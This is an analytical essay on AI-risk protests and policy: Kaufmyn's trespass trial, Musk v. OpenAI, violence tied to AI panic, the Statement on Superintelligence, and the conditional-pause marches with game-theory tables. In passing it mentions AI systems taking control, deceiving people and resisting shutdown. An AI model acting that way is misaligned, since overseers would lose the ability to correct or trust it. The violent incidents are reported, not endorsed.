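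He sentenced her to 14 days in jail. With custody credits, she had to serve seven, starting on 14 August. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. Kaufmyn had guessed that a conviction would mean about 30 days in jail.

District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected "the notion that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". Her office did not explain how the protesters had endangered the public by chaining the door of a closed office. A locked exit can be dangerous in a fire, but none of the four charges concerned that risk.

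Mishaan said she would challenge the order to stay away from OpenAI. Gazetteer SF mentions no appeal against the convictions. Kaufmyn said that she and her colleagues were moving their protests from the companies to City Hall because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". The change of target is sensible for a group that wants a ban, since only governments can impose one. But it also slightly undercuts her defence, because if officials could stop the companies, lobbying them was always a legal alternative.

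### What the jury decided

IBTimes UK reports that Kaufmyn pleaded not guilty and argued necessity, and that the jury rejected the argument. David Krueger, an AI researcher who supported her, says the same in NDTV's account of her jailing. The Israeli news site ynet, in *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026), reports more loosely that the jurors were not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law.

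None of them says whether Begert instructed the jury on necessity, and the District Attorney's announcement does not mention the defence. Jurors can only reject a defence that the judge has put before them. When the trial opened, Kaufmyn was still speaking of what would happen "if we get the necessity defense". Russell's testimony suggests that Begert allowed at least some evidence about the danger of AI, but a judge can hear such evidence and then decide that it is too weak to put the defence to the jury. So it remains uncertain whether the 12 jurors considered and rejected the necessity defence or never had to vote on it.

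Whether or not the jury considered necessity, it found only that Kaufmyn had done what the prosecutors said she did and had no defence for it. If it did consider necessity, she could have lost on any one of the requirements. The jurors may have dismissed the risk of extinction, or they may have believed all of Russell's expert testimony on AI risk and still thought she should have moved to the sidewalk. The verdict does not show which. Nobody had charged OpenAI, so the jury did not have to decide whether the company was endangering the public.

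Kaufmyn took the verdict as a judgment on the danger. She was surprised that the jurors had convicted her after hearing Russell, and said the result "really made me disappointed in humans". According to ynet, she also said that she was not the one who should be in jail. Her accusations had become harsher by the time she was recorded in the county jail. In that recording, broadcast by Democracy Now!, she said that the people building AI "don't care about us" and care only about being "uploaded and made immortal". Developers can be reckless without having such motives, and it would be very hard to prove that a whole industry is seeking immortality. Many of them probably believe that their work will benefit everyone, and a campaigner can accept this and still blame them.

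Krueger suggested that Kaufmyn might go down in history as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". Parks broke the rule she was protesting against when she refused to give up her seat to a white passenger in 1955. Kaufmyn broke trespass law, which she does not oppose, to protest against something legal, so her punishment is a poor illustration of the wrong she wants to end. Russell said that she "stood up for her beliefs and is being punished".

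### Extinction as evidence in Musk v. OpenAI

A few weeks before Kaufmyn's conviction, Russell testified as an expert witness in a much bigger trial in Oakland, over Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The federal judge did not let him talk about extinction. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it $38 million in its early years, claimed that Altman and others had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning it into a money-making company.

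OpenAI's lawyers asked the judge to exclude Russell's testimony. They called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "speculative" and "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, pointed out that Altman had signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside Russell. The Decoder added that as early as 2015, Altman had expected AI to "sort of lead to the end of the world".

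OpenAI's lawyers argued that the dangers of a race were irrelevant to the lawsuit, which they could do without denying that those dangers exist. But "speculative" and "alarmist" are criticisms of the fear itself. If it is alarmist to warn juries about extinction, then the public warning Altman signed was alarmist too.

On 30 April 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers barred Russell from discussing "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios. Musk's lawyer protested that "we all could die because of AI". According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), the judge replied that it was ironic for Musk to argue this while building a company in the same business, and that plenty of people would not want to put humanity's future in his hands either.

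She also said that Russell could testify about "the risks I've found credible", which might suggest that she doubted the others. But her main reason was relevance, since Musk's claims were about a charitable trust. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, adding that a federal court might hold such a trial one day. ABC News reported that witnesses still touched on the fear, which Musk had raised, that superhuman AI might kill everyone.

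The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits of his claims. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims on 18 May, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Extinction had nothing to do with whether OpenAI had betrayed a charity, but it was the whole point of Kaufmyn's defence, and her jury did hear from Russell. The two cases therefore don't really show a pattern of courts refusing to hear about the danger, though campaigners might see one. Both cases raised the question of whether the developers were reckless, but neither court had to answer it. Anyone who wants a judge to answer it will have to sue or prosecute a developer for endangering people, as the four nonprofits have begun to do.

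### Whether such accusations invite violence

If a company is about to kill everyone, a few people may conclude that they are entitled to do anything to stop it. Critics of Stop AI and PauseAI could point to two alarming events.

In November 2025 Stop AI said that Kirchner, one of its founders, had assaulted another member. During an argument with Hall, he had reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Goldman reports that on 21 November callers told the police he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people". The company told its staff to shelter in place. The same day, a judge issued a warrant for his arrest because he had missed a court hearing. The police warned that he might be violent. The next day Stop AI said publicly that it feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies, and that it still cared about him. Kirchner posted that he no longer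 belonged to the group. When Kaufmyn's trial opened, nobody in Stop AI had seen him since his disappearance, and she used the press conference to ask him to get in touch.

The second came on 10 April 2026, when a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw an incendiary device at Altman's home, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. He was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives, according to KQED's *DOJ*, a report on the charges. Someone writing under his name had also complained online that Altman had committed crimes and faced "zero consequences".

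Both groups condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years, none of which, PauseAI said, explicitly called for violence. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, was told firmly that it would, and stopped posting. Stop AI also said it had removed both its founders in 2025, although Gazetteer SF still described Reichstadter as affiliated with the group when Kaufmyn's trial opened. Valerie Sizemore, a Stop AI leader, thought nonviolent organising had become more important because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

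Jenkins, whose office prosecuted both Kaufmyn and the man accused of the attack, blamed "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Altman wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised the two groups, told Goldman that if prominent people keep insisting extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised when a frightened young follower does something extreme. She asked how long "the people fueling AI panic" expect to avoid responsibility.

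Campaigners say that developers carry on despite knowing their products could cause terrible harm, and she says the same of the campaigners and their speeches. If the standard is recklessness, it matters how large the risk is and whether anything justifies taking it. Campaigners can answer that their warnings are true and that few people who hear them become violent. Developers similarly say that the risk is small and the benefits are large. But a listener who attacks someone has chosen to do so, which makes the speaker less responsible. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. He also warns that ignoring their concerns can breed resentment and, at the margins, more extreme behaviour.

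This defends the campaigners' right to warn people, but not every way of phrasing the warning. On the day Kaufmyn's trial opened, Krueger urged people to take nonviolent direct action and said that AI companies "have put a gun to all of our heads". Most people believe they may use force against someone holding a gun to their head, so anyone who uses that image has to explain why force would be wrong here.

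One reason to reject violence is that it would not work. An AI company can replace its chief executive, and its rivals would go on training models whatever happened to him. Violence would fail the test of necessity for the same reason the padlock did, with far worse consequences. But a campaigner who rejects violence only because it would fail would have to change her mind if she came to believe an attack would succeed. Elmore gave Goldman a better reason when she described her own work as "democratic change through democratic means". The campaigners' strongest complaint is that a few people are deciding something that affects everyone's life without asking them, and a person who tries to settle the matter by attacking an executive is doing the same thing.

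## The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". The second condition formalizes the complaint that a few companies are deciding everyone's future without asking. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), is now dated 27 March 2026, but Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) appeared on the day of the launch.

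### Who has to stop, and who would stop them

The demand in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* does not name a company or an enforcer. The preamble accuses many leading AI companies of having "the stated goal of building superintelligence in the coming decade", and journalists supplied the names. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, described the text as "squarely aimed" at companies like Google, OpenAI and Meta.

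In 2023 the institute had described companies caught in a race. Now it based its accusation on their declared goal of building superintelligence within ten years, which makes it much easier to show that they are acting by choice. Sam Altman's own words make the charge more serious. In September 2025 he said that superintelligence could arrive within five years, according to SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). Ten years earlier he had written that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to Ammon News' *Wozniak, Branson, and Hundreds Urge Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*.

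This is still a charge of recklessness, not of intending harm, because a company that aims at superintelligence is not aiming at extinction. The charge also assumes that the companies mean the same thing by "superintelligence" as the signatories do. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and became the statement's best-known critic, suspects that Altman uses the word loosely. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, partly agrees. In their debate, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (Shapira), Tegmark complained that Mark Zuckerberg talked about superintelligence almost as if it had something to do with Meta's glasses. A company could therefore defend itself, embarrassingly but perhaps truthfully, by saying that its stated goal is marketing.

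The signatories ask for a prohibition, which would leave it to governments to stop the companies. Tegmark told O'Brien that he sympathised with chief executives, who feel "an irresistible pressure to keep going", and that he wanted to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the American government stepped in. It is hard to do both, because stigmatising a race means getting people to think worse of those taking part, and people have less reason to do so if the participants cannot help it. Tegmark would do better to blame the companies for aiming at superintelligence, because each of them could give up that goal, or ask for the prohibition, without waiting for the others.

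### Who has to prove what

The pause that the institute requested in 2023 would have ended after six months unless somebody made a case for extending it, whereas the halt it demanded in 2025 would continue until the people who want to build superintelligence had made their case. The institute also wrote in 2023 that developers should be confident of good effects before building powerful systems, but it did not make the length of the pause depend on that confidence.

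The first condition requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, not only that it could be. A laboratory that discovered a reliable method of control would still have to persuade scientists that whoever built the system would use it.

Tegmark defends the reversed burden of proof by pointing to other industries. Companies must satisfy independent experts before they sell medicines or aircraft, and the builder of a nuclear reactor must calculate, before construction starts, that a meltdown is less likely than once in 10,000 years. He also cites thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. He presents it as an American disaster, but the American regulator had refused to approve the drug and most of the affected children were born in other countries, which helps his argument.

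The burden of proof matters so much because the two sides are far apart on the risk. Ball puts the chance that AI systems will take control and kill large numbers of people at around 0.01 percent. Tegmark thinks the chance of losing control is over 90 percent without regulation. Neither man can demonstrate his figure. This uncertainty helps the companies if their accusers have to prove that the risk is substantial, but hurts them if they have to prove that it is small.

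Ball admits that lawsuits are a poor remedy for the worst cases. When he said that a company would be liable for the harm its system did, Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" But Ball thinks Tegmark is asking companies to prove a negative. Aviation regulators check a plane's parts and its maker's procedures against detailed standards, which engineers wrote after long experience, and do not require proof that the plane will never crash. Ball is right that nobody has such standards for a system that can do almost anything, but someone who shares even a small part of Tegmark's fear will see that as a reason to wait.

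Ball also doubted that OpenAI or its rivals would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide would not have sold it either if they had known what it did. On this view, companies need outside checks because even honest executives can be wrong. This view also makes the accusation milder, since a company that would stop if it saw the danger is closer to negligent than reckless.

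Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description fairly represents the first condition but leaves out the second.

### Acting without consent

In the press release, Anthony Aguirre said, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." He was accusing developers of acting without public consent, which is a separate charge from endangering people. The signatories want superintelligence prohibited until scientists consider it safe and the public agrees to it, so scientific agreement alone would not lift the prohibition.

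Even if the scientists were right and the system did exactly what its owner told it to do, it could still do every paid job better and more cheaply than a person. Tegmark expects that people would then depend on handouts from a government or a technology company. Some might be glad never to work again, while others might feel they had lost what made life worthwhile. A company would have made that choice for all of them, which could be wrong even if the system worked as intended, just as it is wrong for a surgeon to perform a successful operation on a man who refused it.

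This charge is easier to prove than endangerment, because nobody claims that the companies asked for the public's consent, but it is harder to show that they needed it. Nobody held a vote on the printing press or the internet, and both put people out of work. Campaigners therefore have to argue that superintelligence would change more than any earlier invention, and less reversibly. That is plausible, but it is a forecast, so this charge also depends partly on the dispute over what AI will do.

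The comparison with surgery is also imperfect because a patient refuses only for himself, while the public decides together and those who are outvoted get superintelligence anyway. The second condition is therefore about democratic legitimacy. A developer can reply that it already has some legitimacy, because elected governments know what it is doing and allow it. As O'Brien noted, Donald Trump's White House had been trying to reduce limits on AI development. Campaigners can answer that voters never faced the question directly, and that most said no when pollsters asked them.

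Ball thinks a public veto would do harm. He imagined a future model, "GPT-7", that was safe and useful but displaced some workers. He expected all nine Supreme Court justices to say no if they had to vote on whether it would take over the world. But he thought a panel of union representatives and other interested parties, asked more vaguely whether it might do harm, could well block it. The second condition does make this possible, since people can withhold their agreement for any reason. However, workers may think the risk to their jobs is a good reason to consult them.

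### The poll published with the statement

Aguirre added, "We did," meaning that the institute had asked humanity. He was referring to a polling firm's online survey of 2,000 American adults, which ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", and their views on developing it divided as follows, with the two approximate figures calculated by subtraction.

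| View on developing superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Never | 30% |
| Only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | About 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | About 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% |

The Future of Life Institute oversimplified two of these numbers. Its summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), presents the 5 percent as supporters of "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". But "normal business processes" describes the status quo at least as well, and including the respondents who chose it would raise the figure to 16 percent. Tegmark went further and said that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who was undecided or content with normal business as an opponent.

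The press release also reported that 64 percent want to wait for scientific agreement on safety. Nearly half of them said nobody should ever build superhuman AI. They would support the prohibition now but would not want to lift it even after scientists agreed that superhuman AI was safe. If they never changed their minds, public support for lifting it could not rise above 70 percent, and the institute has not said whether that would be "strong" buy-in.

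The description may also have influenced the answers. It was even-handed in including both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", but respondents also read that many researchers expect AI to go from expert to superhuman level quickly, perhaps within weeks. Someone who had never heard this might well become more cautious.

In another part of the survey, 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64 percent supported an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe. Yet regulating AI like software was also among the three most popular approaches. People evidently approved of several policies that conflict, so the poll is poor evidence for any particular law. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that a majority of likely voters preferred measures for safe deployment to a ban.

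The institute emphasized the finding that people who knew more about AI were more cautious. Among those with high scores on a test of what AI can already do, 72 percent opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, against 49 percent of those with low scores. But the test included questions about whether AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so having heard the campaigners' warnings could raise someone's score. People who work in AI were much less cautious, and 52 percent of them supported unrestricted development.

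Still, the main result is hard to explain away. Most respondents thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to build superhuman AI, yet most did not want companies to continue as they were. This supports Aguirre's claim that the public had not agreed, at least in the United States. It doesn't show what people in other countries think, though they would also have to live with the consequences.

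### Who signed and who did not

Reported signature counts vary widely because they date from different days and count different people. On 22 October, SpaceDaily reported more than 700 prominent signatories, and Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban* reported more than 800. The Future of Life Institute claimed more than 15,000 signatures in total that day. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) gave over 30,000 on 25 October, and the Center for AI Safety soon reported over 50,000. The total was almost 65,000 around the end of the month, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, which rounds the figure up in its headline.

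By 26 July 2026 the statement had reached only 71,390 signatures, so the great majority of signatories signed in the first ten days or so. The total is still more than twice that of the 2023 letter. About 5,000 of the signatures came through a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. In *Statement on Superintelligence*, plex (2025) wrote that this petition seemed to check names less carefully.

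The signatories were more notable for their range than their number. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former adviser, signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. So did Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The scientists included Yoshua Bengio and several Nobel laureates, among them Geoffrey Hinton. Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, signed, as did the American evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. Most of the headlines were about Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan, who also signed.

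These signatories had different reasons for signing. Tegmark said that Mullen saw loss of control as a threat to national security, that Bannon disliked the idea of workers living on handouts, and that religious leaders were concerned about human dignity. They agree on the prohibition but might disagree about when to lift it, because proof of safety could satisfy Mullen without resolving the religious leaders' concerns.

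Tegmark wrote to the heads of all the major American developers but did not expect them to sign. Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action* lists Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, among those who did not. Altman and Amodei had signed the extinction statement in May 2023, which did not commit them to anything, but signing this one would have meant calling for a ban on their own industry's goal. Musk had signed the 2023 letter while quietly founding his own AI company.

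Some of their employees did sign, including, according to the institute, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It is a little awkward to keep working for a company while calling for a ban on what it is trying to build, but it is not hypocritical, since a person can want a law that binds every company without believing that resigning would achieve anything. These signatures make it harder for the companies to dismiss the demand as the work of people who don't understand AI.

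### The critics and the organisers' replies

Ball mainly objects that nobody has defined superintelligence well enough to ban it. He expects that by about 2030, AI systems will have solved most open problems in mathematics and will write software and legal arguments better than any human. He thinks such a system could be very useful and not especially dangerous, but a law against superintelligence might forbid it. The institute's own documents define the term differently. In the statement, superintelligence significantly outperforms everyone on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while in the press release it only has to outperform everyone on "most" of them. Companies would probably reach the press release's threshold years before the statement's.

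Tegmark replied that the vagueness was "not a bug, but a feature". He argued that people first agreed child labour should be illegal and later worked out what counted as a child and as labour. Without mentioning superintelligence, the law could list the harms that society will not accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require companies to show that their systems will not cause them.

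This answers the problem of definition well, but it changes the demand. Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now describing a licensing regime for powerful AI. Under it, a company could build a superintelligence once it had satisfied the regulator, even if the public had not agreed. Drug companies may develop and test a medicine before they are allowed to sell it, whereas the signatories want to forbid development.

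Ball objects that the scientific consensus may never come, because researchers cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it under controlled conditions. If the prohibition forbids this, nobody can meet its first condition. If it exempts an approved group, that group has a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, and Ball fears tyranny more than he fears losing a race with China. He said he would have kept quiet about a statement that simply opposed ever building superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory and former OpenAI employee, who had assumed that the organisers included the conditions to win over people like Ball.

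The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses this exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He doesn't think anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, but he expects people to settle for an acceptable level of risk, as they do with most things. The statement requires consensus, not proof, so the organisers could adopt this reading, although they spoke of proof in summarising the poll. Mowshowitz also notes that many of the loudest critics do not expect superintelligence for years. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter, despite having said that even human-level AI was not coming soon. If he was right about that, a ban on superintelligence alone would not have stopped any work for the time being.

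One reader of the post, who had signed the statement, had the opposite worry. He wanted the ban to also cover AI that only matches human ability, because its owner could make it superhuman just by adding hardware.

The statement also leaves out the harm AI already does. Newport, who was not writing about the statement, thinks the companies will never build superintelligence and objects to "the eccentric way" they work. If he is right, a ban would forbid something impossible and do nothing about the existing harm. Even some signatories seem to have wanted a different text. One of them, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, complained about AI that grooms children and turns people into "slop junkies". Companies could keep selling such AI under the prohibition.

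Other critics say that rival states would ignore a ban. Mindplex called the statement "well-intentioned but ultimately futile", and Ball doubted that governments would ever cooperate closely enough to enforce a ban. Tegmark answers by distinguishing a race for wealth and military strength, in which countries can compete by building AI tools that they control, from a "suicide race" to release something that nobody controls. He is confident that the Chinese Communist Party will not join the latter, because it likes control.

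His evidence is partly an anecdote from Musk, who told Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence built in China would end up running the country, and reported "a lot of long faces". This is weak evidence because, although the Chinese government has good reason to avoid a system it believes it cannot control, it might believe its own engineers when they say they can control it. Tristan Harris, another signatory, cited a better precedent, the understanding between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. It shows that the two governments can agree about AI, though neither had to give up much.

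### The statement in late 2026

The organisers have since become more specific about whom they accuse. In March 2026 the institute and a coalition of unions, churches and campaign groups published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). According to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the declaration keeps the prohibition and both conditions, and adds safeguards for children and labels on AI-generated material. It also calls for criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. Cuthbertson (2026) reports in *Yeni yapay zeka bildirisi beklenmedik kesimleri birleştirdi* that the organisers deliberately left out industry representatives this time.

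In September, Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) asked every country to require AI companies to guarantee that their systems are safe before developing them and again before releasing them. It also asked for a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. This second request partly answers Ball, because a law can describe an activity more easily than a level of intelligence. Four days later, in *We must pressure AI companies*, the institute's policy director, Brakel (2026), asked governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until researchers have made it safe, but he did not say that the public should agree to it first.

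Some people who want to slow AI development do not seek an open-ended prohibition. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, argues that people cannot prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). A fixed date is easier to write into law than a requirement for consensus, but it could arrive before anyone has learned to control the technology.

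Both plans need governments to act. Twenty-two countries declared in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control, a much weaker step than prohibiting superintelligence. Tegmark had hoped to stigmatise the race until the American government stepped in, but that same week Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

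## The 2026 marches asking chief executives for a conditional pause

A ban requires government action, but a chief executive can promise at any time to stop if his rivals do. Michaël Trazzi asked for that promise during his hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in September 2025. In 2026 his group, Stop the AI Race, took the same request to AI companies' offices in San Francisco.

### The demand and the marches

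By July the marchers demanded that the chief executive of every major AI lab "publicly commit to pausing frontier model development" if "every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) explained that he joined that month's march because he admired the demand. He would have stayed away from a march against AI in general, but this one had an objective that somebody could meet.

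The wording had varied before then. On an early event page for the march in March, Stop The AI Race (2026) called for independent auditors to check that every lab had stopped. A later version left out the auditors and the word "credibly". Some journalists left out the condition. Futurism reported that the marchers wanted "a complete stop to AI development", while exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* (2026) correctly described a pause that depended on the other labs stopping too.

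Before the first march, SFist (2026) complained that the organisers had not explained what a pause was supposed to accomplish. Trazzi later answered in part that people would keep using existing systems and researchers would turn from building more capable models to narrower applications and safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. The demand still doesn't include a condition for ending the pause.

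On 21 March the marchers walked from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI. Futurism put the crowd at nearly 200, and the event page lists 189 attendees. Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history, though PauseAI had drawn about 300 people in London three weeks earlier. The 11 July march went from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hindustan Times, relying on the San Francisco Chronicle, reported over 200 people, and Sloan estimated the "low hundreds".

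On 14 November the group announced rallies in about 20 cities. About 150 people turned out in San Francisco, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*, or about 100, according to HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race*. An organiser in Paris counted about 100 people there.

Thirteen groups took part in July. *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (2026) repeated the blogger Scott Alexander's joke that the marchers were "about half from our conspiracy and half from random anti-data-center-type groups". *You should come to The AI Protest*, a LessWrong post, warned AI company employees that they might hear people shouting "Quit Your Job". It also said they would not be marching against their employers, who had accepted the goal in principle but "stopped short of committing".

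### Anthropic's dropped pledge

The organisers' main grievance in March was that Anthropic had just dropped a safety commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, 25 days before the march, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that contained no such promise.

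Stop The AI Race accused Anthropic of dropping the pledge "quietly". That is unfair, because the company announced and explained the change in a blog post, as *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports. The change also wasn't the only reason for the march, since the early event page, apparently written in February, doesn't mention it.

Anthropic attributed the change to a "collective action problem". It argued that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do, so if one paused to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that promising to act alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

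*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research group GovAI, explains Anthropic's second reason. Under the old policy, the company had to add expensive safeguards or stop once it declared that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, so it had a reason not to make that declaration.

The old pledge was also weaker than it sounded. In the first version, from 2023, a footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a bad actor was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version also let it do so if any rival was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but concedes that people easily got the impression that it was "binding [itself] to the mast". Williams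 and Freund add that Anthropic did not correct that impression. Many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but the fairer complaint is that it let people rely on a promise with a large exception in a footnote.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and its reasons for going ahead with them. The company could therefore report that the risk was unacceptably high and still carry on. Williams and Freund think such a report would cause much less alarm than a pause. But anyone who wanted to accuse Anthropic of recklessness could then cite the company's own statement that it knew the risk was unacceptably high.

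Anthropic's reasons apply only to a promise to pause alone, so it could still promise to pause if everyone else does, which is what the marchers asked for.

### What Hassabis and Amodei had already said

Stop The AI Race told the other chief executives that Demis Hassabis had "taken the first step". By its account, he said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to stopping if every other lab did, but that international coordination was a major obstacle.

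Other accounts of what Hassabis said in Davos are consistent with this. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) summarises his interview there with Bloomberg. He wanted an international institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to take the final steps towards human-level AI. Since international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment", he suggested cooperation between the heads of the labs instead. On a panel with Dario Amodei, he said "a slightly slower pace" would be good, according to Infinity Compliance's *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop*. Amodei replied, "I prefer your timelines," referring to Hassabis's forecast that such AI would take longer to arrive.

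Hassabis had not promised anything. "Open to" is weaker than "expects to", and Trazzi later refused to accept even "expects" from Anthropic as a commitment. The organisers may have praised Hassabis in March mainly to embarrass the other three, since in July they marched to Google DeepMind and asked him again.

The organizers may also have been generous in describing Amodei's position. On the early event page, he says he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause if coordination were possible. On the later page, he says he would "figure something out" if the two of them were the only ones in the race. The second version commits him to much less, and its condition isn't met because other developers are also in the race.

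### The argument from competition

The developers' best reply to any demand to stop is that a careful company near the front of the race makes the world safer by carrying on. If it stopped, its rivals would keep to their schedules and hire its staff. The dangerous system would arrive perhaps a few months later, and a company that takes fewer precautions would build it. The careful company could no longer study the most capable models, because it wouldn't have one. Even if every American company stopped, Chinese developers could continue, and Hassabis thinks the best of them are "maybe only six months behind".

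Someone who argues this way is offering a justification, since he claims that building is the right thing to do. The justification can work only if his company really is more careful than its rivals, which every company can claim. He also has to assume that nobody would follow if his company paused. Williams and Freund doubt this, arguing that a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal of danger and might have led others to act.

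The marchers don't need to win these arguments, because they concede the developers' main point in their demand. "Slowing down requires coordination, not unilateral action," Stop The AI Race wrote. If Amodei made the promise and Sam Altman refused to, Anthropic could keep training models at full speed without breaking it.

The wording is flawed because companies that each promise to pause if the others do may all continue, each waiting for another to stop first. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested avoiding this by having each company promise to stop once every major company has made the same promise. The pause would then start when the last company signed. Trazzi also wants the agreement to come first. "Once we have everyone agreeing on this conditional pause," he said, "we can enforce this."

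A harder problem is that the condition covers every major lab in the world. The marchers could collect promises from all the American chief executives and still get no pause if one Chinese company refused. The executives would get some good publicity for their promises without having to pause.

### When promises are enough

Whether promises would work depends on what the companies want. Suppose there are only two, A and B, and each can pause or race. In these tables a higher number means a better outcome for a company, and A's number comes first.

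In the first case, each company likes a joint pause best.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to race, A will race too, because 2 is better than 1. If A expects B to pause, A will pause, because 4 is better than 3. The companies may therefore end up racing only because each expects the other to. Promises can fix this, since neither company gains by breaking its word.

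A doesn't have to be certain that B will pause. If the chance that B pauses is p, pausing is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) to A and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so pausing is better when p is more than 50 percent. But if pausing while B races were a disaster for A, worth −5 instead of 1, A would need to be more than 87.5 percent sure that B will pause. Even two companies that sincerely want to stop might then ask for inspectors.

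In the second case, each company would most like to race while the other pauses.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. Even if both promise to pause, both will break the promise and get 2 each instead of the 3 they could have had.

Inspectors could change this. Suppose they catch a cheating company with probability q, and the other company then starts racing again, which leaves the cheater with 2. Cheating is then worth 2q + 4(1 − q) on average, which is less than 3 when q is more than one half. Inspectors would therefore be enough if they caught most cheaters in time.

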